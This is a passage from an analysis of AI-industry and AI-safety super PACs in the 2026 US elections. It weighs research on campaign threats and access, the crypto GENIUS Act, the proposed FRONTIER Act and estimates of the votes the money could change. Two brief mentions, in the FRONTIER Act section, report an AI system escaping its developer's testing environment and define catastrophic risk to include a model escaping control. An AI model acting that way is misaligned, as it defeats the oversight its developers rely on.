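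Candidates who campaign on guns may differ in many other ways from those who don't, so Meisels compared how much different kinds of groups gave to the same candidate. For example, if a candidate campaigned on the environment but not on animal rights, Meisels tested whether environmental groups gave more than animal-rights groups, after allowing for how much each kind of group usually gives.

Candidates raised substantially more from groups whose issue they emphasized. The effect was largest for incumbents in absolute terms, but largest for candidates who were not in office relative to what they would otherwise have received. Donations from issue groups rose for all candidates after they won office, but the rise was twice as large for those who had campaigned on the group's issue. Issue groups therefore look for new champions in primaries and keep supporting them in Congress.

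Meisels also found that donations followed what members said about the issue in their campaigns more closely than what they did about it in Congress. One possible reason is that a member's legislative record depends partly on which bills leaders allow to advance, so it is a poor guide to the member's priorities. But the finding means a member can keep a group's support without achieving much for it.

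AI was not one of the nine issues, and Meisels studied donations to candidates, not independent spending by super PACs. The study's theory still helps explain the two AI networks. It predicts that companies seeking favorable treatment under obscure regulations will try to win over whoever is in office, because few voters pay attention and members have no fixed views. Groups with a prominent moral or political cause should find it harder to change members' minds, so they have more reason to elect people who already agree. AI policy has elements of both, since many voters have opinions about AI but hardly any have opinions about the wording of a preemption clause.

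Leading the Future's spending fits both descriptions. It looks like an effort to keep on good terms with members, in its support for the incumbents Val Hoyle and Ritchie Torres, and to elect new allies, in its spending on open seats in Texas and Georgia. The choice of safe seats does not settle which motive matters more. In Meisels's account, a group seeking access should prefer safe districts and a group seeking new allies should gamble on competitive ones. But a super PAC seeking new allies also has good reason to enter an open primary in a safe seat, because the winner is almost certain to reach Congress.

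The AI networks face a difficulty that Meisels's groups mostly avoided, because the ads for the candidates they funded mostly left AI out. A candidate who puts gun control on a website has made a public promise that voters and opponents can quote later. If a network relied instead on private answers to its questions, it has weaker evidence of what the candidate cares about, and the candidate would risk less by changing position.

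Protecting an incumbent can also be worth more than electing a newcomer, if the incumbent is a real ally and might lose. The closest example is Public First's support for Valerie Foushee. If the money saved her, it kept a member with some seniority in Congress, whereas a newcomer with the same opinions would have started at the bottom. But if her challenger would have voted the same way on AI, the network gained only that seniority. A network that considers only its own candidate's views, and not the rival's, will overestimate what its spending achieved.

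## Influence through threats and access

An AI network can also gain votes in Congress without replacing anyone, either because members fear it will spend against them or because they give more of their time to donors. Counting the nominations that money changed would miss this influence, which could be greatest where a group spends the least.

### The iceberg model

Economists have long wondered why companies spend so little on politics, given how much governments can do for them. The federal sugar program was worth over $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, yet the industry contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argued that visible contributions may be a small part of an industry's influence. A group can reward a candidate who helps it, and can also threaten to fund the opponent of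 one who refuses.

In their model, two candidates compete for a seat. Voters dislike the policy the group wants, so supporting it costs votes, while campaign money wins them. In simplified form:

candidate's lead = initial lead − votes lost by supporting the policy + effect of own money − effect of opponent's money

Suppose a legislator leads by 4 points, the group has enough money to move the race by 3 points, and supporting the group's policy would lose the legislator 1 point. If the legislator refuses, the group funds the opponent and the lead falls to 1 point. If the legislator complies, the lead falls only to 3 points, and the group spends nothing. A legislator who cares only about winning would comply with any demand that lost them less than 3 points. If the group also offered the legislator money worth 3 points, it could demand a policy that lost them up to 6 points.

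In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if the candidate won't help. The candidate then has as much reason to comply as if the group had offered $12,000.

They also estimate how large the sugar industry's threat could have been. Eleven of its political action committees (PACs) each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could give one candidate. Together they could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House member. Across 435 seats, the threat totals $48 million, 40 times what the industry's PACs actually gave House candidates. But the PACs had only about $800,000 in reserve, enough to carry out the threat against seven members, so they could threaten the whole House only if almost no member defied them.

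Chamon and Kaplan checked the model's predictions against House elections from 1984 to 1990. Groups that supported both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, only 7.4% of their money went to contributions that offset each other, whereas older models predicted an almost even split. These groups also gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close races, as the model predicts. But groups that merely wanted to be on good terms with likely winners would behave in much the same way, so the data do not show that any legislator gave in to a threat.

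*Citizens United* removed the limit on what a group could threaten to spend independently. In the model, removing the limit always increases a group's influence, but it may reduce what a large group actually spends, because the threat alone may now be enough.

### What makes a threat work

Chamon and Kaplan assume that the group can commit itself to punishing a refusal. A real legislator has to guess whether it will. A simple rule for a member who cares about re-election is to comply if:

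chance of an attack × damage from an attack > cost of complying

Suppose a member who refuses a demand has a 20% chance of being attacked, and an attack would lower the member's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Refusing then lowers that chance by 2 points on average. Voting for an obscure clause on preemption might barely affect the member's chance of re-election, so the threat works. It fails if the demand is to publicly support an unpopular data center, because doing so might lower that chance by 5 points. A member with strong convictions has a further reason to refuse.

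Whether a group carries out a threat depends partly on how much it values its reputation for following through. Once a member has voted against the group's wishes, punishing them costs money and can't change that vote. A group interested only in one bill would therefore have little reason to follow through, but a group that expects to make demands for years might do so to keep its threats believable. Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Alex Bores makes more sense as a way to make its future threats believable than as an attempt to get better votes on AI from one seat.

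The strength of a threat also depends on how many members defy it. Leading the Future ended the 2026 elections with just over $20 million, enough to attack ten members at $2 million each. A member who defied it alone would be an obvious target, but if 50 members defied it together, each would face about a 20% chance of an attack.

An attack also needs a challenger who can benefit from it. Most House incumbents win their primaries easily, and ads against a member with no serious opponent are mostly a nuisance. Chamon and Kaplan did not model primaries, but George Latimer's campaign against Jamaal Bowman suggests that the promise of money can help recruit a challenger.

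Finally, the member must know what the group wants. If the group punishes support for a moderate bill as much as support for a strict one, the threat gives the member no reason to choose the moderate bill.

### How much legislators fear primaries

Legislators seem to worry about primaries, though mainly about the voters in them. In *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong (2020) asked state legislators whether general-election voters, primary voters or donors might punish them for compromising. They mostly feared punishment from primary voters.

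This fear appears to affect votes. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject 'Half-Loaf' Compromises?*, Anderson and colleagues asked 257 state legislators how they would vote on a hypothetical bill moving the gas tax halfway from its current rate to the rate they preferred. 23% said they would vote no. Legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish them for a compromise were 21% less likely to vote for it. This is a correlation, and legislators who dislike a compromise may tell themselves that voters dislike it too.

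Legislators' fear of primary voters is also partly mistaken. In a survey experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that most primary voters rewarded legislators for compromising, and only those who opposed the particular compromise punished them. But the researchers think this minority could still be dangerous, because it could support a strong challenger or persuade less informed voters that the legislator had done something wrong. A super PAC can pay to do both. So although legislators fear donors less than primary voters, donors may gain influence by threatening to turn those voters against them.

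Using a model of House elections, Cox estimates that without super PACs, Democratic incumbents would have been 1.4% more likely to take an extreme position rather than a moderate one. Pressure from the other party's super PACs mattered more than pressure from a member's own side. The effect is small, but the model places candidates on a single left–right scale, and a member could abandon a bill on AI testing without moving on that scale.

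### What contributions buy

Most research on money and legislators' conduct is about ordinary contributions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC contributions influenced votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make members less supportive of the donors' positions.

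The paper's own analysis used the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while a change of party was associated with a change of more than 30. The effect of contributions disappeared when the same member was compared at different times, meaning that members who received more money from business did not start voting with it more often.

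One exception is Thomas Stratmann's estimate, cited by Ansolabehere and colleagues, that the House would have narrowly voted to end the sugar subsidy in 1985 without the industry's contributions of about $192,000. The subsidy survived by 267 votes to 146. If the estimate is right, money can matter a great deal on narrow subjects that most voters ignore, and many clauses in an AI bill would fit that description.

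Threats could also explain why most studies find little connection between contributions and votes. A member who complies to avoid an attack may receive no contributions, so a study of contributions would miss the influence. But this makes the threat theory hard to disprove, because it is consistent with contributions having a large effect or none. Better evidence would come from comparing members who changed position after a threat with similar members who received no threat.

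Stock prices can also be used to test whether politicians repay companies that support them. If they do, a company's shares should rise when its candidate narrowly wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) looked for this in nearly 19,000 elections and found no gain, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. They could rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found gains of between 1.7% and 6.8%, but in a narrower sample of close special elections.

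Neither result settles the question for AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Even 0.3% of that is about $3 billion, far more than either AI network has raised. The test would also miss a threat that worked on both candidates, because the company would get its policy whoever won, so the election result would not move its share price.

#### Access to members

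The evidence that money buys meetings is better. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its members who lived nearby, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The email to a random third of the offices called these members "local campaign donors," and the email to the rest called them "local constituents."

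Among offices told that the people requesting a meeting were donors, 12.5% offered the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of offices that thought they were meeting constituents. The chance of getting any meeting hardly differed, so the donors mainly gained access to more senior people. The email did not say that they had given to that member. Kalla and Broockman suggest that members may favor donors partly in the hope of future contributions, or to keep the money from an opponent.

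The experiment provides little evidence about votes, since only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. But access may be especially valuable on AI, because members without firm views need advice on technical details, and the people who advise them can influence a bill without threatening anyone.

#### State laws after *Citizens United*

Studies of state laws come closer to measuring the effect of a threat. Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, compared states much as Klumpp and colleagues did, but looked at laws instead of election results. They compared each state where the ruling had ended a ban on corporate spending with a weighted average of the states that had no ban, chosen to match the path of that state's laws before 2010.

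After the ruling, the top corporate tax rate in the affected states was about 4% lower than the comparison predicted (about 6.7% instead of 7%, for example). The states also made it harder to win lawsuits against companies. The researchers found no significant change on abortion, guns or the government's power to take private property, where companies had little or no common interest. If the changes had happened only because Republicans won more seats, abortion and gun laws would probably have changed too.

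Independent spending by companies and unions in the affected states was still only about a fifth of what candidates raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the amount may not matter much if officeholders know that companies could spend more when their interests are threatened. This is close to Chamon and Kaplan's theory, but Gilens and colleagues did not observe companies making any threats.

A later study, *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), casts doubt on the tax result. It examined the same ruling ten years on and found no statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax breaks or revenue. Its estimates allow for a moderate effect on corporate tax rates, so the two studies may be compatible. Together they suggest that a small effect on business policy is plausible and a large one is unlikely.

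### Crypto and the GENIUS Act

Supporters and critics of AI super PACs both point to crypto as proof that the method works. In 2025, the year after the crypto super PAC Fairshake's first large campaign, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins. These are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar.

On May 8, 2025, every Senate Democrat voted against advancing the crypto bill. Eleven days later, 16 of them voted to advance it, and 18 eventually voted to pass it, according to Our Revolution, a progressive group that opposed it. In July, 102 House Democrats voted for it, Corbett (2025) reported in *102 House Democrats, Including Jeffries, Help GOP Send Crypto Bill*.

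The 11-day reversal looks like evidence of pressure. Fairshake had announced $116 million for the 2026 elections, and its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told the Associated Press that "everything remains on the table." The Associated Press' *Democrats drawing closer to crypto industry despite Trump divisions* reports that hours before the second vote, a group tied to the crypto exchange Coinbase emailed senators' offices to warn that the vote would affect the senators' crypto ratings. The industry had made a clear demand and had money ready to spend, and few voters were likely to punish a senator over stablecoins.

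But many of these Democrats were returning to an earlier position. Nine had announced in early May that they couldn't support the current version. The Senate Republican Leader's office pointed out that four of them had voted for the bill in committee in March. Opposition had grown after President Trump's crypto company issued its own stablecoin, which let the president profit from the market that the bill would regulate. White's *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* noted that the no votes on May 8 included Ruben Gallego, who had received $10 million in support from crypto super PACs in 2024. His vote suggests that money did not simply buy loyalty, since his support would then have been among the most secure.

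Senators also had a reason unrelated to campaign money to change their votes. The majority leader, John Thune, promised that Democrats who helped advance the bill could try to amend it on the floor, though he later broke the promise, according to White. Fairshake's money was available for both votes, so it alone cannot explain why senators voted differently the second time. Both the warning email and Thune's offer were new by then.

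Views from before the 2024 election also explain part of the support. Earlier that year, 11 members of the Senate Democratic caucus had voted with the industry to overturn guidance on how banks account for customers' crypto, according to the roll call in Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*. Three had left the Senate by 2025. One of the remaining eight, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, voted against advancing the GENIUS Act (The Nation, 2025), moving away from the industry's position after its big election campaign. The earlier votes were also cast under pressure, because Fairshake had already spent $10 million against Katie Porter. The two measures also differed, and a senator who wanted stricter oversight of crypto could reasonably have supported a stablecoin law.

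White House support helps explain why Republicans backed the bill, but for Democrats, Trump's involvement was a reason to vote no. The effect of ordinary lobbying is harder to separate from the threat of election spending. By White's count, seven crypto companies spent over $2 million on lobbying that included the bill. They may have persuaded some senators on the merits, but even if lobbyists never mentioned it, senators could also know that the companies' allies have $116 million for elections.

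The best statistical evidence comes from an Institute for New Economic Thinking study of House Democrats' votes on the bill. Each $1,000 from crypto interests was associated with a 0.2% increase in the odds of a yes vote. Compounded, $100,000 would correspond to about 22% higher odds, enough to take a member from an even chance of voting yes to about 55%. Conservative Democrats and those from districts with more high-income households were also more likely to support the bill. A 1% increase in households earning over $200,000 had the same association with the vote as about $36,000 in contributions.

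These figures probably exaggerate what the contributions achieved, since donors look for members who already agree with them. They also do not measure the effect of fear, because a member who received nothing from the industry but voted yes to avoid a hostile campaign would make the link between money and votes look weaker.

More money did not win Democratic votes for the next crypto bill once supporting it meant appearing to accept the president's crypto profits. In January 2026, Fairshake announced that it had $193 million. The next day, a Senate committee advanced the CLARITY Act, a broader set of crypto rules, with no Democratic votes (Fortune, 2026). Republicans had rejected an amendment on government ethics. Senator Cory Booker, who led the Democratic negotiators and had voted with the industry in 2024, said the White House had made an agreement "infinitely harder."

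Crypto money probably helped the GENIUS Act. It gave senators who were open to the bill a reason to keep negotiating and made opposition feel riskier. But the money had this effect on a subject few voters followed, where many members were already sympathetic, and it failed when complying became more politically damaging.

### Whether AI money has frightened legislators

Fear of AI industry spending is hard to document because a legislator who drops a bill to avoid an attack has good reason to give another explanation. Legislators who defy the industry can publicize the pressure in their campaigns. Public examples therefore probably make legislators seem more willing to defy the industry than they are.

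New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case of a softened AI safety law. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes brought it closer to California's law, as the industry wanted, but they do not show that she feared a super PAC. She may have wanted similar rules in both states, or responded to companies' arguments that the original bill was impractical.

Leading the Future then accepted the weakened law but still attacked Bores, while leaving Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor, alone. Legislators might conclude that supporting AI rules is safe but leading the effort is dangerous, which could deprive AI safety bills of the leaders they need. They might also conclude that compromising wouldn't protect them from attack, which would give them less reason to do it.

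Members of Congress think about outside money. Representative Marc Veasey told Axios that people "have to figure out how to work in that world," which sounds more like adapting to the spending than defying it, though he was talking about crypto and pro-Israel groups as well as AI.

There are also signs that the threat has not silenced people. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, who had campaigned against AI super PACs in Utah, said after winning his state Senate race that "the issues and my focus won't" change. But the pressure to drop his AI bill had come from the White House, so his case is mostly evidence about a different threat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it telling that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. A group trying to frighten other legislators would normally want credit for a win.

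Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that members of Congress were introducing more AI bills than before. He has an interest in saying so, and the rapid progress of AI models would have prompted more bills anyway. If Leading the Future discouraged some members, other pressures were evidently stronger. By July, Republicans had also tried and failed several times to preempt state AI laws, even though Leading the Future's network had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's House commission on AI, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing." Preemption is the network's main demand, so these failures are fairly good evidence that the network had not yet intimidated Congress as a whole with its money. It could still have discouraged individual members from sponsoring stricter bills.

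The November results should weaken the threat further. Members saw Leading the Future's best-funded general-election candidate lose and saw Democrats campaign against data centers across the country. Both make siding with the industry seem riskier. But the elections did not show that the network's attacks are harmless. Bores lost, and a member in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary like his than from a swing between the parties. Leading the Future has also said it will be active in 2028. The threat is probably still strongest for an incumbent who is vulnerable in a primary, on a technical vote that few people are watching.

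### Whether safety groups can deter too

The same logic applies to groups that want stricter AI rules. Most voters think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, which gives these groups an advantage. If supporting a safety bill wins votes, even a weak threat is enough to persuade members, but threats are also less necessary. A threat would matter most on details that voters never hear about, such as whether a law lets companies choose their own testers.

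Safety groups have been slower to build a reputation for punishing opponents. Public First has mostly supported candidates, and members with safe seats can do without its help. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together came closer to the method Chamon and Kaplan describe by attacking industry-friendly candidates. The Democratic wave probably explains most of their targets' defeats, but the threat can still work if nervous incumbents believe the attacks caused them.

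Public First's support for candidates such as Alex Mealer, who favored uniform national rules, could also make its demands less clear. If members can get its support while siding with the industry on preemption, they have less reason to fear opposing Public First.

When both sides can spend, their threats partly cancel out. If a member expects to lose 2 points from angering Leading the Future and 2 from angering Public First, the threats give no reason to prefer either side, and the member can follow voters, party leaders or personal conviction. A safety group could then be useful without threatening anyone, by promising to defend members whom the industry attacks. Public First's expensive support for Bores was an example. He still lost, but the support showed other legislators that they might not have to face an attack alone.

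Threats are also better at stopping legislation than at producing it. Outside groups can easily see whether a member voted for a bill, but they can't easily tell whether the member worked seriously on its details or quietly let it die in committee. This helps the industry when safety groups want a testing law, because members can satisfy the industry by doing nothing. On preemption the positions are reversed, because the industry needs Congress to act and safety groups only need enough members to refuse.

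## How many votes in Congress the money could change

Congress has held few recorded votes on AI risk. In the best-known one, on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have given the industry preemption without any federal safeguards in return.

The House had passed the same bill, including a ten-year moratorium, by 215 votes to 214 in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted yes, then said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill. House members were voting on a huge package of tax cuts and split almost entirely by party, while senators of both parties agreed when they could vote on the moratorium by itself.

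Even the Senate vote doesn't reliably show what members wanted. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the moratorium was clearly going to lose. His vote alone would make him look like an opponent of preemption.

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress passed its annual defense bill without the preemption language. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so full preemption needs an act of Congress.

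### The FRONTIER Act

By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main bipartisan bill on catastrophic risk came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Their first draft, in June, would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

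Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and larger companies have more duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
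| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed outside organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table. "Catastrophic risk" means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of this kind, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating a suspension order could cost a company $10 million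 a day.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary lists New York's RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois as targets of this clause. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Some House Democrats called on Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

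If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The 2025 amendment will then remain the clearest roll call on AI risk.

### What members' positions seem to follow

So far, party is a weak predictor of where members of Congress stand on AI safety. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, and nearly all senators voted the same way on the moratorium. Party mattered much more in the House vote on the whole tax bill, which is consistent with studies of party pressure.

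Constituents and state officials seem to have influenced the Senate vote. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, wanted to protect a Tennessee law that bans using AI to copy musicians' voices without permission. Republican governors had also objected to losing their states' powers.

Committee seats also matter, at least for who writes the bills. Obernolte and Trahan sit on Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that received their bills. But members who care about technology try to get onto such committees, so their interest may have come before their seats.

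AI super PACs cannot explain the 99–1 vote, because Leading the Future launched the following month. They may have influenced positions since then, but developments in AI are an obvious alternative explanation. Bullock saw a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which has powerful hacking abilities, in April 2026. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, explained her support for the FRONTIER Act by pointing to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Her statement appears in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

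There have been too few votes so far to separate these influences statistically, and the content of the bills makes this harder. The FRONTIER Act combines the national standard that Leading the Future wants with some of the safeguards that Public First wants, so a member elected with either network's help could vote for it. Members backed by different networks would be more likely to disagree on amendments, such as one that removed the preemption clause or required the government to approve a model before its release.

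### The votes needed to pass a law or stop one

A bill has to get through every stage below, while its opponents need to win at only one.

| Stage | Needed to pass | Enough to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | The chair's cooperation and a majority | Usually the chair alone |
| House floor, if all 435 vote | 218 | 218 |
| Senate vote to end debate | 60 | 41 |
| President | A signature | A veto |
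| Overriding a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate |

The Senate's 60-vote threshold favors those who prefer no new law, which on model testing means the industry's allies. If a testing bill has 60 supporters, a group opposed to it needs to change only one senator's mind. If the bill has 50, its supporters have to find ten more votes, and the group doesn't need to do anything.

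On preemption, the advantage is reversed, because safety groups need only 41 senators to block it. This gives the two sides a reason to bargain. The industry needs some members who want safeguards to vote for preemption, and safety groups need some members who want uniform national rules to vote for federal testing.

The Senate can pass certain budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans tried to enact the 2025 moratorium this way by tying it to federal broadband money. Such bills must deal mainly with taxes and spending, so this route works better for a condition on federal funds than for a detailed law on model testing.

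### Prospects for 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with the remaining races undecided. House Democrats can pass an AI bill with 38 votes to spare. In the Senate, they need four or five Republicans to overcome a filibuster, depending on who wins the last seat. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

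In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and would preempt fewer state laws. Hashim thinks their election defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that members of Congress will fear Leading the Future less after its losses. Hashim also thinks AI companies will soften their opposition, which could help persuade Trump to sign.

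That timetable seems optimistic. Trump's signature is the hardest part to predict, as Hashim admits, and passing a bill in the Senate will require a compromise. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) noted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats who won varied widely and had little consensus, and expected them to split under pressure to deliver results. A party with 55 senators can block a bill that only preempts state laws even if 14 of them defect. But to pass its own bill, it needs to keep nearly all of them and win over several Republicans.

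Congress also faces pressure in the other direction, toward regulating AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the election could bring a federal standard, though it would not end the patchwork of state laws. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had already found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September, but warned that the process might be slow.

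WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) listed government funding, due by December 11, and the defense bill among the outgoing Congress's remaining tasks. Leaders could attach AI provisions to either.

Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 senators or the president, and WilmerHale expects them to use these powers to examine how companies test their models before release. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, a tracker by Hendrix and Jackson (2026), quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, promising a "wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia. These investigations depend on who chairs the committees, and the election changed that far more than AI money did.

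### A worked estimate

The number of votes that AI money changes by altering nominations is:

expected votes changed = primaries where money could matter × change in the chance of nomination × chance that the two rivals would vote differently × chance of winning in November

This counts votes on a single AI bill. It covers both networks together and assumes that each supports the candidate closer to its views.

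The first input is the easiest to judge. The two networks had entered about 39 primaries by early July, but in some of them the incumbent was never in danger of losing.

The change in the chance of nomination is harder. The experiments and Cox's model suggest that a large campaign moves the vote by somewhere between 1 and 5 points, but this has to be converted into a chance of winning. Suppose that the outcome of a two-candidate primary is uncertain, so that the final margin typically differs from expectations by about 20 points. Then:

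change in chance = Φ((expected lead + 2 × gain in vote share) ÷ 20) − Φ(expected lead ÷ 20)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a lead into a probability of winning. The gain is doubled because every vote taken from the rival moves the margin by two. The results are:

| Candidate's position before the ads | Effect of gaining 1.2 points | Effect of gaining 5 points |
|---|---|---|
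| 50% chance of winning | +5 percentage points | +19 |
| 90% chance of winning | +2 | +6 |

The same ads help a candidate about three times as much in an even race as they help a strong favorite. The AI networks mostly backed favorites, so the bottom row may describe their spending better.

No one has measured how often two candidates in the same primary would vote differently on AI. Hall's study of House primaries implied a difference of at most about 13 votes in 100 across all subjects, but a network can look for races where the candidates differ more on AI.

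The chance of winning in November should be about 95% in a safe seat. The networks' 2026 record was worse. Only 32 to 35 of the roughly 45 candidates they backed will sit in Congress.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries where money could matter | 15 | 30 | 40 | Assumed, based on a count of about 39 |
| Change in the chance of nomination | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Assumed, based on measured effects on vote share |
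| Chance that the rivals would vote differently | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Assumed |
| Chance of winning in November | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Low figure measured in 2026; others assumed for safe seats |
| **Expected votes changed** | **0.02** | **0.9** | **3.8** | |

In the middle case, an election cycle of AI spending changes about 0.9 votes on a given bill, nearly all of them in the House. If the races are independent, the spending has a 42% chance of changing no votes and about a 5% chance of changing three or more. The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, or about $59 million per changed vote.

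The middle case is probably optimistic. It assumes a 10-point increase in the chance of nomination, which is more than the table above shows for a favorite, even with the larger effect on vote share. The high case requires good luck or good judgment on every factor at once.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the general election. Replacing a member with one from the other party changes, on average, about 39 of every 100 votes cast from that seat, so 40 such replacements would change about 16 votes on a typical bill. AI may divide the parties less than other subjects do, but the general election could still change many times as many votes as the primaries.

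The 0.9 figure also adds together votes gained by opposing sides. If Leading the Future accounts for 20 of the 30 races and Public First for 10, the industry gains about 0.6 votes and the safety side about 0.3, a net gain of only about 0.3 votes for the industry.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts with the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Votes at its low value | Votes at its high value |
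|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of nomination | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Chance that the rivals would vote differently | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Primaries where money could matter | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| Chance of winning in November | 0.68 | 0.9 |

The effect on nominations matters most, because its high value is ten times its low one.

A network may find it easier, though, to choose races with a larger difference between the rivals than to increase the effect of its ads. Doubling either one doubles the number of votes changed. If returns to spending diminish as Cox assumes, doubling the effect of ads would take four times as much money. Finding races in which the candidates disagree about AI might take only a questionnaire and some research into their records.

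Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose that in half of the 30 races, money raises the chance of nomination by 20 points, but the rivals agree on AI. In the other half, the rivals have a 60% chance of voting differently, but money has no effect. The averages are still 0.10 and 0.30, so the formula gives 0.9 votes, but the money would not change any votes.

In 2026, the networks put 42% of their primary money into the contest between Bores and Lasher, who agreed on AI.

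### Rival spending and later elections

The estimate assumes that the AI money in each race is unopposed. That was roughly right in 2026, when the two networks fought over the same seat only in New York, but it could change as each learns where the other plans to spend. If opposition cancelled three-quarters of the effect in a third of the races, the middle case would fall from 0.9 votes to 0.6. If the networks opposed each other in every race as they did in New York, the middle case could fall close to zero, even though spending would be much higher.

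Repeated spending works in the other direction because members stay in Congress. If 85% of them return after each term, the votes gained in one election shrink only slowly, and each new election adds to them:

| Elections with the same level of spending | Votes changed on a given bill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| Many | 5.7 |

The donors can afford to continue. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. But the gains in the table depend on a network continuing to find new open seats and on its members' views on AI staying as distinctive as when they first ran. The main federal law may also pass in the first two or three years, long before most of these gains arrive.

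### Deterrence across all 535 members

Fear of being attacked needs a separate line, because it can affect members whose races the networks never entered:

votes changed by deterrence = 535 × share of members whose vote changes because of fear

| Share of members | Votes changed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 10.7 |

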